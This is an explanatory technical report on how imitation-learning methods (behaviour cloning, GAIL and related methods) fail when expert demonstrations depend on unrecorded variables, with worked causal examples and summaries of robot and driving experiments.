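# How behaviour cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn compare when expert demonstrations are confounded by unobserved variables

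## Imitation when the demonstrations depend on unrecorded variables

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a skilled demonstrator. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call the demonstrator the expert, whether that is a human driver, a hand-written algorithm or several demonstrators together. The program being trained is the imitator. Engineers use imitation when nobody can write down a good numerical score for the task, or when learning by trial and error would take too many attempts.

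Behaviour cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn are four common methods of imitation learning. In their standard form, they all assume that the demonstrations record everything that shaped the expert's choices. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, argue that realistic systems rarely meet that assumption. In the running example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a driver reacts to car horns, but the dataset contains only images.

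### Basic terms

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed, and an action is what the expert or imitator does in that state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over one run of the task, and the demonstrations are a collection of expert trajectories. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The reward is a number that measures how well the task is going. In imitation learning, the data don't include the reward, but the goal is still to achieve a high one.

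The occupancy measure of a policy counts how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, usually with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with γ between 0 and 1.

Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected total reward if the reward depends only on the states and actions included in that measure. If a hidden variable also affects the reward, their expected totals can differ.

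In a sentence each, the four methods work as follows.

- Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem and predicts the expert's action from the state.
- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the imitator's, and trains the imitator to fool it, which pushes the two occupancy measures together.
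- SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) assigns a reward of 1 to every step of the expert's and 0 to every step of the imitator's own, then runs reinforcement learning on the mixture.
- IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) fits a single soft Q-function to the expert's behaviour (the expected future reward of an action, plus a bonus for keeping later choices random), and this one function yields both a policy and an implied reward.

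### Causal diagrams, colliders and do()

Tagor and colleagues give a toy problem small enough to work through by hand. A robot at a junction must pick one of two routes to a goal. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, and the sheltered route succeeds three times in four regardless. While the expert is recording demonstrations, the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes have the same 75% chance of success. The expert can't observe the wind and has no reason to prefer either route, so it takes whichever one it happens to be facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The imitator has no record of which way the expert was facing. It has a compass instead, which gives the right direction in calm air and the wrong one in wind. (The original also has a variable for the side the goal is on. Leaving it out changes none of the numbers below.)

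A causal diagram of this problem has five variables:

facing → route → success ← wind

facing → compass ← wind

An arrow means the variable at its tail helps determine the variable at its head. Facing is a parent of route. It is also a common cause of route and compass, so route and compass correlate even though neither affects the other. The compass is a collider, a variable that two arrows point to.

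Holding a common cause fixed removes the correlation it produces between its effects, whereas holding a collider fixed creates a correlation between its two previously uncorrelated causes. In the example, the wind is unrelated to which way the robot is facing. But whenever the compass points to the exposed route, either the robot is facing that route in calm air, or it is facing the sheltered route and the wind has flipped the needle. Among these moments, if you know which way the robot is facing, you know the weather with certainty. This correlation comes entirely from selecting moments with the same compass reading.

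Using the compass as a policy input is this kind of selection, which statisticians call conditioning on the compass. It opens the path route ← facing → compass ← wind → success, so the expert's choice of route becomes correlated with the wind, even though the expert knew nothing about the wind.

Such correlations are why causal inference distinguishes observing an action from setting it. P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y among the cases where the expert chose a. P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y if an intervention sets the action to a, which means deleting every arrow into the action and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Likewise, do(π) means replacing the expert's whole decision rule with a policy π, which is what happens when an imitator trained on observational demonstrations is deployed.

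*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment's recovery rate in the records is very different from the rate if everyone received it. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a physician gives treatment A to those aged 0.8 or more and treatment B to everyone else. Patients recover under A if they are younger than 0.4, and under B if they are younger than some lower cut-off, say 0.2. In the records, nobody on A recovers, while 25% of those on B do. Yet 40% of patients would recover if everyone received A, and only 20% if everyone received B. The better treatment looks useless in the records because the physician gave it only to patients whom neither treatment could help.

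Suppose an imitator that can't see age copies the physician's proportions, prescribing A at random to a fifth of patients. It cures 24%, against the physician's 20%. In a variant of the clinic with different numbers, the physician's recovery rate is 0.5 + α and the imitator's is only 0.5 + 0.5α. With a hidden variable, then, the imitator can do better or worse than the expert, and there is no reason to expect the two to match.

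### Expert-only variables, shared noise and misleading sensors

Hidden variables can enter the data in several ways, and the remedies differ. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put two of them into a single example about airline tickets. Pricing staff set a profit margin, and they know about seasonal demand and upcoming events. The final price also moves with operating costs, which fluctuate and which the staff do not know when they set the margin. The dataset contains profits (the state) and final prices (the action), but neither demand nor costs. In symbols:

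aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵋ

Here π_E is the expert's policy, uₜᵒ is the seasonal demand that only the expert sees, and uₜᵋ is the cost fluctuation that nobody sees, with an average of zero. Suppose the imitator predicts the price from the whole history hₜ of past profits and prices. With unlimited data it learns

E[aₜ | hₜ] = E[π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) | hₜ] + E[uₜᵋ | hₜ].

The term with π_E is the best available guess at what the staff intended. It is a valid target, though imperfect because the season is missing. The cost term contaminates what the imitator learns. It would be zero if costs were unrelated to the history, but high costs also reduce profits, so a low profit is partly a sign of high costs. The imitator therefore learns to raise prices after low profits by more than the staff intended. When it sets prices itself, costs push them up again.

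Shao and colleagues simulated this market and trained imitators on 40 trajectories of 500 steps. Cloning did about as badly as a random policy, whether it used the current state or the history, which could in principle have revealed the season. A method that filtered out the costs but ignored the season recovered some of the expert's reward, and their own method, designed for both variables, came closest to the expert. The simulation was built to contain both problems, so it gives little evidence of how often they occur together in practice. It shows that inferring the season doesn't help while the costs still contaminate the target.

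Seasonal demand is an expert-only variable: the expert sees it and acts on it, and the imitator does not see it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the term privileged information. The car horn belongs here too, as does the tail light of the car in front in Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, where drones film a motorway from above and miss the lights that drivers respond to. What the imitator lacks in these cases is information, and sometimes it can get the information back. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, gives the example of a stop sign that a self-driving car's sensors miss: if all the surrounding cars slow down, the imitator can work out that it should too. (Reading the history has its own hazard, latching, in which the imitator repeats its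 own past actions.)

Operating costs are shared noise, a disturbance hidden from both the expert and the imitator. Swamy's example is a quadcopter pilot who tries to fly straight while a steady wind pushes the craft off course, so the recording shows swerves. An imitator that mistakes these for the pilot's intentions will add its own swerves to those the wind causes. The imitator needs to filter this noise out rather than infer and copy it. Noise that affected only the action and was independent at each step would average out with enough data. Noise causes harm when it affects both the state and the action, either at the same time, as the airline's costs do, or because it persists from one step to the next.

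A misleading sensor, such as the robot's compass, is an observed variable that correlates with the expert's actions only through hidden variables. Shao and colleagues discuss another example, the brake indicator on a car's dashboard. A hazard makes the driver brake and braking turns on the light, so an imitator may learn to brake when the light is already on. They note that earlier studies of this problem assumed the hazard was somewhere in the observations, so the problem need not involve a hidden variable. Misleading sensors are hard to catch because they improve prediction on the demonstrations. When the compass points to the sheltered route, the expert takes that route six times in seven. This correlation holds only as long as the wind blows as often as it did during recording. A change in the distribution of hidden variables between demonstration and use is called a deployment shift.

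### The assumption of no unobserved confounders

A hidden confounder is a variable missing from the imitator's data that influences both the expert's actions or observations and something else that matters, such as the outcome. Standard imitation learning assumes there are none. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, an imitator gets exactly the expert's distribution of rewards if it copies the observed conditional, which is the probability of the expert's action given what the imitator observes. The proof requires that the imitator observes every parent of the expert's action in the causal diagram, and that no hidden variable influences both the action and anything else in the diagram.

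The argument is short. Write z for the parents of the action. The expert's outcomes follow

P(y) = Σ P(z) P(a | z) P(y | a, z), summed over z and a.

When the imitator chooses the actions, π(a | z) replaces P(a | z) and the other two factors stay the same. P(y | a, z) doesn't change because, without a hidden common cause of a and y, observing a and setting a give the same distribution over y for a given z. If π(a | z) equals P(a | z), the imitator's outcomes therefore have the same distribution as the expert's.

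This works without knowledge of the reward, which is a large part of the appeal of imitation. However, the guarantee is only that the imitator matches the expert's performance, so a mediocre expert produces a mediocre imitator. It also applies only if the imitator has learned the expert's conditional distribution over actions perfectly.

The conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. The data omit the robot's facing, which influences the expert's action but affects success only through the route. An imitator can match the expert exactly, in any wind, by ignoring the compass and taking the sheltered route two-thirds of the time. When the diagram is known, a graphical test can identify safe sets of inputs like this one, which excludes the compass.

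### Confounding is not compounding error

Imitators also fail because of compounding error, which can occur without hidden variables. An imitator trained on finite data makes small mistakes. A mistake takes it to a state slightly outside the demonstrations, where its predictions are worse, so it makes a larger mistake and drifts further. With an error of ε per step over T steps, the standard bound on the lost reward grows as T²ε. Shao and colleagues' bound reduces to this one when there are no hidden variables.

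From the outside the two failures can look alike, since in both a policy that scored well on the demonstrations goes wrong in use. The junction example separates them. There is only one decision, so errors have no chance to build up, and the demonstrations include every combination of observation and action. Tagor and colleagues work out the exact success rates for an imitator that always takes the expert's most likely route given the compass, before and after the wind rises from a quarter of the time to three quarters:

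| Policy | Wind as in the demonstrations | Stronger wind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Imitator that follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Imitator that ignores the compass and copies the expert's proportions | 0.750 | 0.583 |

More demonstrations from the original wind would not help the compass-follower. It has already correctly learned the distribution of the expert's actions given the observed variables, but that distribution is the wrong thing to copy.

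The usual fixes for compounding error do not change that conditional. Some add noise to the expert's controls during recording so that the data include recoveries from mistakes, and others give more weight to the states the imitator is likely to reach. Tagor and colleagues prove that no such reweighting can correct the compass-follower. If coverage is full and the policy can choose separately for each observation, the best prediction for a given compass reading is the same however much weight that reading has, so a fix has to change which variables the policy uses.

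Removing the misleading sensor does not prevent compounding error either. In the same group's simulated mazes, a cloned policy with properly chosen inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where successful runs took around 300 steps. In a large maze, where they took around 700 steps, the figure fell to 71.2%. The robot followed the expert's path at first, then wandered off it and could not get back.

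Hidden confounding can lead to compounding error. Swamy points out that when the expert acts on something the imitator must infer, the imitator is bound to make mistakes early in a run, before it has seen enough to infer it, and those mistakes carry it away from the demonstrations. DAgger, which asks the expert what it would do in the states the imitator has reached, was designed for compounding error, but Shao and colleagues note that earlier work found it effective against hidden confounders too. It needs an expert who is still available to answer questions, so it can't be used with only a fixed set of recordings.

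## Behaviour cloning under confounding

Behaviour cloning chooses the policy under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, write the loss for a network with parameters θ as

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ).

The sum runs over every recorded pair of observation oₜ and action aₜ. The observation is what the imitator receives, which may be less than the expert saw. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that the imitator gets only the action the expert selected, not the probabilities the expert gave to the alternatives. Cloning has to recover those probabilities by averaging over many similar moments.

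### What cloning learns from unlimited data

With unlimited data, the average loss at an observation o splits into two terms:

E[−log π(a | o)] = H(P(· | o)) + KL(P(· | o) ‖ π(· | o)).

H is the entropy of the expert's actions at o, a measure of how varied they are, and it doesn't depend on the imitator's policy. The KL divergence is zero if π(· | o) matches P(· | o) and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π(a | o) = P(a | o), the observed conditional. Other losses give a summary of the same conditional. Squared error gives the average action, and counting mistakes gives the most common one.

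Nothing in this derivation refers to the expert's reasons. Let u stand for whatever the expert acted on that the recording omits. Then

P(a | o) = Σᵤ P(u | o) π_E(a | o, u).

The expert's policy π_E stays the same across environments, but P(u | o), the frequency of each value of u given the observation, depends on the conditions during recording. Cloning combines the two into one function. Copying that function is safe if the expert's choice depends only on recorded inputs and that dependence stays the same at deployment. Otherwise the cloned policy contains a guess about u, which may be out of date and can do harm even when it is accurate.

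### The route-choice example in full

The junction example from the previous section shows both kinds of harm with exact numbers. The version below restores the goal side, as Tagor and colleagues set it up. Every variable is 0 or 1, and ⊕ gives 0 if its two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ.

- Goal side Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expert and the imitator both see it.
- Orientation O is 1 (facing the sheltered route) two times in three. Only the expert sees it.
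- Wind U is 1 when the wind blows, a quarter of the time during the demonstrations. Nobody sees it.
- Compass W = O ⊕ U, so wind reverses the needle. The imitator sees it.
- Turn X = Z ⊕ O is the expert's action. It puts the robot on route A = X ⊕ Z = O, the one it was facing, with 0 for exposed and 1 for sheltered.

The goal side only determines which turn leads to which route, so orientation and wind leave four cases to count:

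| Facing, and route taken | Weather | Probability | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Calm | 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | Exposed |
| Sheltered | Calm | 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 | Sheltered |
| Exposed | Wind | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | Sheltered |
| Sheltered | Wind | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 | Exposed |

The observed conditionals follow:

P(A = 0 | W = 0) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/6) = 3/5

P(A = 1 | W = 1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/12) = 6/7

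Whichever route the compass points to is the more likely one, so a deterministic clone, which always takes the most likely action, follows the compass.

Now let the wind blow a fraction s of the time. In calm air the compass is right, so the clone takes the exposed route a third of the time and always succeeds there. It takes the sheltered route otherwise and succeeds three times in four, for a total of 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6. In wind the needle flips. The clone takes the exposed route two-thirds of the time, always fails there, and collects only 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 from the sheltered route. The expert takes the exposed route a third of the time whatever the weather. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

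| Policy | Success rate | s = 1/4 (demonstrations) | s = 3/4 (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1/2 + (1 − s)/3 | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that follows the compass | 5(1 − s)/6 + s/4 | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Clone that copies the probabilities 3/5 and 6/7 | 173(1 − s)/210 + 87s/210 | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Always the sheltered route | 3/4 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Subtracting the compass-follower's formula from the expert's leaves exactly s/4, so the damage grows in proportion to the wind.

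The clone that copies the probabilities is the more instructive failure, because it has solved the cloning problem perfectly. In the original wind, its combinations of goal side, compass reading and turn occur exactly as often as the expert's, and it takes the exposed route a third of the time overall, as the expert does. But the expert takes that route equally often in calm and windy moments, whereas the clone takes it 30% of the time in calm air and 45% of the time in wind. Because the clone relies on the compass, its decisions depend on the weather, and in the wrong direction.

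That lowers its performance by about three percentage points before anything has shifted. By the usual two-standard-error rule, an engineer would need roughly 1,900 runs of each policy to tell 0.721 from 0.750, so this failure could easily go unnoticed in testing.

The policy in the bottom row of the table, which always takes the sheltered route, beats the expert at deployment partly by luck. It is the deterministic clone trained without the compass, and it chooses that route because the expert happened to face that way more often. If the expert had faced the exposed route two times in three, the same training method would have produced a policy that always picks the exposed route and falls from 0.750 to 0.250 in the stronger wind. The policy that ignores the compass and keeps the expert's two-to-one proportions is still the dependable one.

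Discarding inputs indiscriminately is also unsafe. A clone that also ignored the goal side would turn left or right at random, and its success rate at deployment would be 0.500 instead of 0.583.

### Why reweighting the data doesn't help

Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some observations more weight in training can't correct the compass-follower. For a deterministic policy π, let C_π(z, w) be the probability that π disagrees with the expert at observation (z, w), and let d(z, w) be any set of non-negative weights.

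1. The weighted training loss is Σ d(z, w) C_π(z, w), one term per observation.
2. Following the compass disagrees with the expert 2/5 of the time when the needle points to the exposed route and 1/7 of the time when it points to the sheltered one. Going against the needle disagrees 3/5 and 6/7 of the time. The compass-follower therefore has the smallest C at every observation.
3. Since the weights are never negative, the compass-follower also has the smallest weighted sum, whatever the weights are.
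4. Some robust methods minimise the loss under the worst weighting in some set. The compass-follower's loss is no higher than any rival's under each weighting, so its worst case is no higher either.
5. Some methods also subtract a penalty for weightings far from the data. The penalty doesn't depend on π, so it can't change the ranking.

The same argument holds for the log loss, with the 3/5 and 6/7 probabilities in place of the compass-follower.

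The proposition covers plain behaviour cloning, cloning with adversarial weights, and three published methods: DR-BC, which guards against every distribution of states within a fixed distance of the data; OptiDICE-BC, which takes its weights from an offline reinforcement learning method; and DrilDICE, which is restricted to distributions that a policy acting in the environment could produce. In the example, they all return the compass-follower, whose success rate is 0.396. The needle points to the sheltered route 7/12 of the time in the demonstrations and 5/12 at deployment, but a method given this information in advance would still fit the same prediction to each reading.

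The proof assumes that the demonstrations cover every observation and that the policy can choose separately at each one. A real network working from camera images has to trade errors at some observations against errors at others, so the weights do affect what it learns, but there is no reason to expect this effect to favour the right inputs. The proposition also gives no measure of the damage, which depends on how far the conditional moves. In the same group's simulated mazes, cloning lost much less when the wind disturbed the compass only slightly.

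More importantly, the proposition covers only weights that depend on observations. Weights that also depend on the expert's actions can work, because they change the conditional distribution of actions given observations. *CUPID* (2025) includes a task in which a robot must pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls tended to come with a white background. When the background was white at test time, the cloned policy often pulled horizontally despite a book on top, and it succeeded 44% of the time. The method identified the demonstrations responsible for the failures, which were horizontal pulls in front of white, and rebalanced the dataset, raising success to 84%. This repair requires evidence about which demonstrations lead to failure, which the demonstrations alone don't provide. The problem was also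 easier than one with an unobserved confounder, because the stacked book was visible and the policy only had to attend to it.

Recording the same expert again in the stronger wind would also change the conditional, reversing the relation between the compass and the expert's choice. The expert would take the sheltered route six times in seven when the needle pointed to the exposed one, and the exposed route three times in five when it pointed to the sheltered one. A deterministic clone trained on those recordings would always go against the compass and succeed 60% of the time, slightly more often than the expert. If the wind then dropped to its original level, the clone would succeed 81% of the time and the expert 75%. This would again be luck, because the cloning loss doesn't measure success.

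### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the best-known demonstration that extra inputs can make behaviour cloning worse. Its motivating example is the dashboard brake light from the previous section. When the dashboard is masked, the policy learns to watch the road instead of the light. De Haan et al. call the unmasked policy's failure "causal misidentification", but most later work calls it "causal confusion".

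The experiment compares two versions of five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version, the imitator also sees the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a small symbol drawn on the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaces that number, or the screen has no symbol. Both versions use the same demonstrations and identical networks, so they differ only in whether the imitator sees the previous action.

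As the dataset grew, the original policies approached the expert's reward. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. Both kinds had almost no error on held-out expert data, and in Pong the confounded policy played worse despite its lower validation loss.

The same pattern had already appeared in realistic driving data. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues (2019), who cloned drivers in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without the car's past positions as input. The version with history predicted the held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When driving, however, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The spreads around these averages are wide, but the version with history did worse on every driving measure.

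This failure differs from the one at the junction, which more demonstrations will never fix. Here the previous state and action correlate the misleading input with the expert's action, and the confounded imitator sees the previous action directly. If the expert acts on the current state alone, the conditional distribution of actions in the demonstrations, given the state and the previous action, is the expert's policy. Unlimited demonstrations with full coverage would therefore teach the imitator to ignore the extra input. But real demonstrations rarely contain moments when the previous action predicts the next one badly, so a policy that relies on it fits them just as well. That would explain why some confounded policies caught up when given more data.

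Statistics computed from the demonstrations couldn't identify the bad input either. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's current action, and the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so ranking inputs by how well they predict would keep the previous action. A standard causal discovery test checks whether an input is still informative once the previous state and action are known. Under that condition, all three inputs carried less than 0.03 bits. The simulator computes each state from the one before, so even a true cause adds almost nothing, and the test would discard it.

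*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* trains one network on random subsets of the inputs, with the chosen subset as an additional input, and then searches for the subset that works best. One way to search is to run the policies and compare their total rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, this closed most of the gap to the original policies within tens of episodes. The other way is to ask the expert what it would do in states where the policies' actions differ most. This also helped on those two tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it failed on the Atari games.

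Either way, the method needs something beyond the recordings, and the bad input must visibly hurt performance during the search. At the junction, a search in the original wind would have to detect the same tiny gap, between 0.721 and 0.750, as testing does.

### Robot and driving policies in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on physical robots also show policies relying on the wrong input, but none of them isolates a hidden variable as the cause, and some of the failures have simpler explanations.

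Many robot policies receive camera images together with the robot's own joint angles or gripper position, which engineers call the proprioceptive state. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a pretrained robot-control model, on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder. The table was 80 cm high in all of them. They then tested the policies at other heights, with 30 trials in each condition:

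| Inputs | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and body state | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The same, with the height reading corrected by hand for the new table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Images and body state, with random noise on the height in training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, from two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The five policies perform the same at the training height. Correcting only the height reading by hand made every trial succeed again, so the fault lies in that reading. Two other policy architectures also never succeeded at new heights when given the body state, but succeeded in 87% and 93% of trials without it. The overhead camera caused a similar problem. With the table at 100 cm, a policy using all the cameras never succeeded, while one using only the wrist cameras always did.

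Like the compass, the height reading combines something the demonstrator cares about, the gripper's height above the table, with something the data don't record separately, the height of the table. But the table never moved during the demonstrations, so the network had also never seen readings like the new ones, a gap in coverage that the junction example doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues describe the failure as overfitting to the training trajectories, which can't be distinguished from confounding using their data.

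Removing the body state worked only when the remaining cameras showed enough of the task and the policy predicted movements relative to the gripper's current position. Even the images-only policy never succeeded at a new height when it predicted absolute positions or joint angles.

Changing how a policy receives an input can work better than removing it. In *When Absolute State Fails*, Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 demonstrations to train a robot on rails to pick up bottles at the back of a shop shelf. The robot succeeded in 2.5% of trials when the policy received its absolute position on the rails, 20% when the policy received no position, and 37.5% when it received the position relative to where each episode began. The three versions also encoded their actions differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the change in input.

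In *AnchorVLA4D* (2026), adding the body state raised success in simulation from 40.6% to 51.0% but lowered success at opening a real drawer from 60% to 50%. The simulated demonstrations were much more varied, which fits the idea that a policy relies on a shortcut when the shortcut works throughout its training data. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) finds that earlier studies also disagree on whether the body state helps, with some attributing the harm to overfitting and others to causal confusion.

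Adding an input can also remove confounding. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) studies a robot that pulls objects out of a crowded space. When the demonstrator felt a strong push from the left, the robot moved right. A policy without force sensors learned to associate that movement with whatever the camera showed at the time, and repeated it later when nothing was pushing. Adding force readings gave the policy access to the true cause. In this report's terms, force had been an expert-only variable, and recording it was a more direct fix than removing the camera.

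Pooling more data doesn't automatically break these associations. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes them to large robot datasets being made up of smaller ones that each have little variety and overlap little with the others. An irrelevant detail such as the background can then indicate which smaller dataset a scene came from, and therefore which action to expect. The source dataset acts as a common cause of the scenery and the behaviour, and adding another narrow dataset may only add another shortcut.

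In driving, the usual suspect is ego status, meaning the car's own speed and recent motion. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) cites a finding that a simple network using ego status can outscore elaborate planning systems. Such scores often come from open-loop tests, which compare a predicted path with the recorded one and never let the policy drive. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) reports that models with access to the car's past motion excel in open-loop tests and do worse in closed-loop ones, where the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. This is the pattern from *Grand Theft Auto V* again, on newer models. (Long histories have a cost in robotics too: in *Workspace Models* (2026), success fell as the task required the policy to remember more.)

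*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) addresses this problem with a separate network branch that plans from the surroundings alone and encodes the scene without ego status. Its planner relied less on the shortcut and generalised better in complex scenes. However, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) describes shortcut learning as an open problem for driving systems of this kind. Newer systems add a language model to interpret the scene and score better in closed-loop tests, but it remains unclear whether they have learned the causes of good driving or new shortcuts through language.

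## GAIL under confounding

Unlike behaviour cloning, which fits a policy without running it, GAIL runs the imitator in the environment throughout training and compares its behaviour with the expert's. This comparison can miss errors caused by confounding because it covers only the recorded variables. Two policies can match exactly on those variables while one receives twice as much reward as the other.

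### The training loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which the expert does better than any alternative, then trains a policy on that reward by trial and error. Many earlier algorithms had to repeat the trial and error each time they adjusted the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together bring the imitator's occupancy measure close to the expert's, and built an algorithm that does this directly. Its structure is based on generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier that separates its images from real ones.

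Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its pairs of state and action. These runs are called rollouts.
2. Adjust the discriminator, a classifier whose output D(s, a) estimates the probability that a pair came from the imitator and not from the expert.
3. Adjust the policy to earn more of the reward −log D(s, a), which is high for pairs that look like the expert's. The update counts rewards over the rest of the run, so an action can pay off by leading to expert-like states later. A limit on the size of each update protects the policy from noisy estimates.

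The next round needs fresh rollouts, because the estimates in step 3 hold only for the policy that produced the data. This makes GAIL on-policy. It needs an environment or simulator in which to run the imitator's policy, but not the task's true reward or further help from the expert.

The whole procedure searches for a solution to

min over π, max over D:  E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

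The first average is over the imitator's pairs and the second is over the expert's. (Some papers swap the roles of D and 1 − D.) H(π) = E_π[−log π(a | s)] is the policy's entropy, also discounted over time, and λ sets the size of the policy's bonus for acting randomly. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in eight of their nine tasks.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

D*(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a)),

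where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the imitator and the expert. Substituting D* into the objective leaves, apart from a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two measures, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. When they are equal, D* is 1/2 everywhere. The discriminator is then guessing, and every pair earns the same reward, so the policy has no reason to change. Without an entropy bonus, this exact match is the ideal end of training.

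### Why an occupancy measure identifies a policy

If the imitator observes the full state, matching the occupancy measure means matching the policy. The measure is a product of two factors:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) d(s), with d(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

Summing over actions gives d(s), the discounted number of visits to s. Dividing by it recovers the policy:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), summed over a′.

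The ratio is undefined for states that the policy never visits, but its choices there make no difference to the run.

The link also works in the other direction. If p₀ is the distribution of starting states, the visits must satisfy

d(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) d(s), summed over s and a.

For a given policy, this is a set of linear equations, one per state, with exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. Policies and occupancy measures therefore correspond one to one.

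This argument needs the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) to be the same for the expert and the imitator, so *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) states the result for a single environment. A hidden variable can break this condition even when the environment stays the same, if it influences both the expert's action and the next state. How often s′ follows (s, a) in the recordings then partly reflects what the expert knew when it chose a, and an imitator that chooses a without that knowledge will reach s′ more or less often. Dividing the expert's recorded occupancy measure by its state visits still gives a policy, which is the observed distribution of actions given the state, but running that policy may not reproduce the recorded occupancy measure.

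### What the guarantee assumes

GAIL's guarantee about performance rests on two assumptions. The first is that the reward depends only on variables that the discriminator sees. The expected reward Y of any policy can then be written as

E[Y | do(π)] = Σ r(s, a) ρ_π(s, a),

with the same function r for the expert and the imitator, so equal occupancy measures give equal rewards. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a formula of this kind can survive hidden variables if the inputs meet a condition on the causal diagram. In that case r(s, a) is E[Y | s, a], the expert's average reward for the pair. A hidden influence on the reward does no harm, for instance, if the expert's action carries no information about it once the inputs are known. At the junction, this is true of the wind as long as the compass is left out.

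The second assumption is that the imitator can reproduce the expert's occupancy measure. It can if it observes everything the expert observes, because the expert's own policy is then one of its options. If the expert acts on a variable the imitator can't observe, there may be no policy that brings the divergence to zero. GAIL still minimises the divergence, but the policy that does this may not be the one with the highest reward.

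Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, give the example of a driver who follows a speed limit that the dataset omits. The imitator learns the driver's average speed, so it could crash on winding roads and hold up traffic on motorways. The problem disappears in heavy traffic, when the driver's speed no longer depends on the limit.

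### A hidden coin

The smallest example of the failure has two actions and no visible state. A fair coin decides which action pays. The expert sees the coin and always picks the matching action, for a reward of 1. The recordings contain only the actions. Here is how often each combination occurs for the expert and for an imitator that picks at random:

| Coin | Action | Reward | Expert | Random imitator |
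|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The discriminator doesn't observe the coin, so its input reflects only the total for each action, which is 1/2 in both columns. D* is therefore 1/2 for both actions, and the divergence is zero. The imitation is perfect by GAIL's measure, but the imitator earns 1/2 while the expert earns 1.

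In the demonstrations, both actions always receive a reward of 1, so r(a) = 1 for each, and the reward formula wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for every policy. The actions were always rewarded only because the expert could see the coin when choosing them.

GAIL misses a better policy only when the coin is biased, because any imitator that can't see a fair coin gets an average reward of 1/2. Suppose action 1 is the rewarded action 70% of the time. The expert then picks it 70% of the time, and an imitator that matches this frequency gets an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Always picking action 1 would raise the average to 0.70, but the discriminator would easily detect that action 0 was missing.

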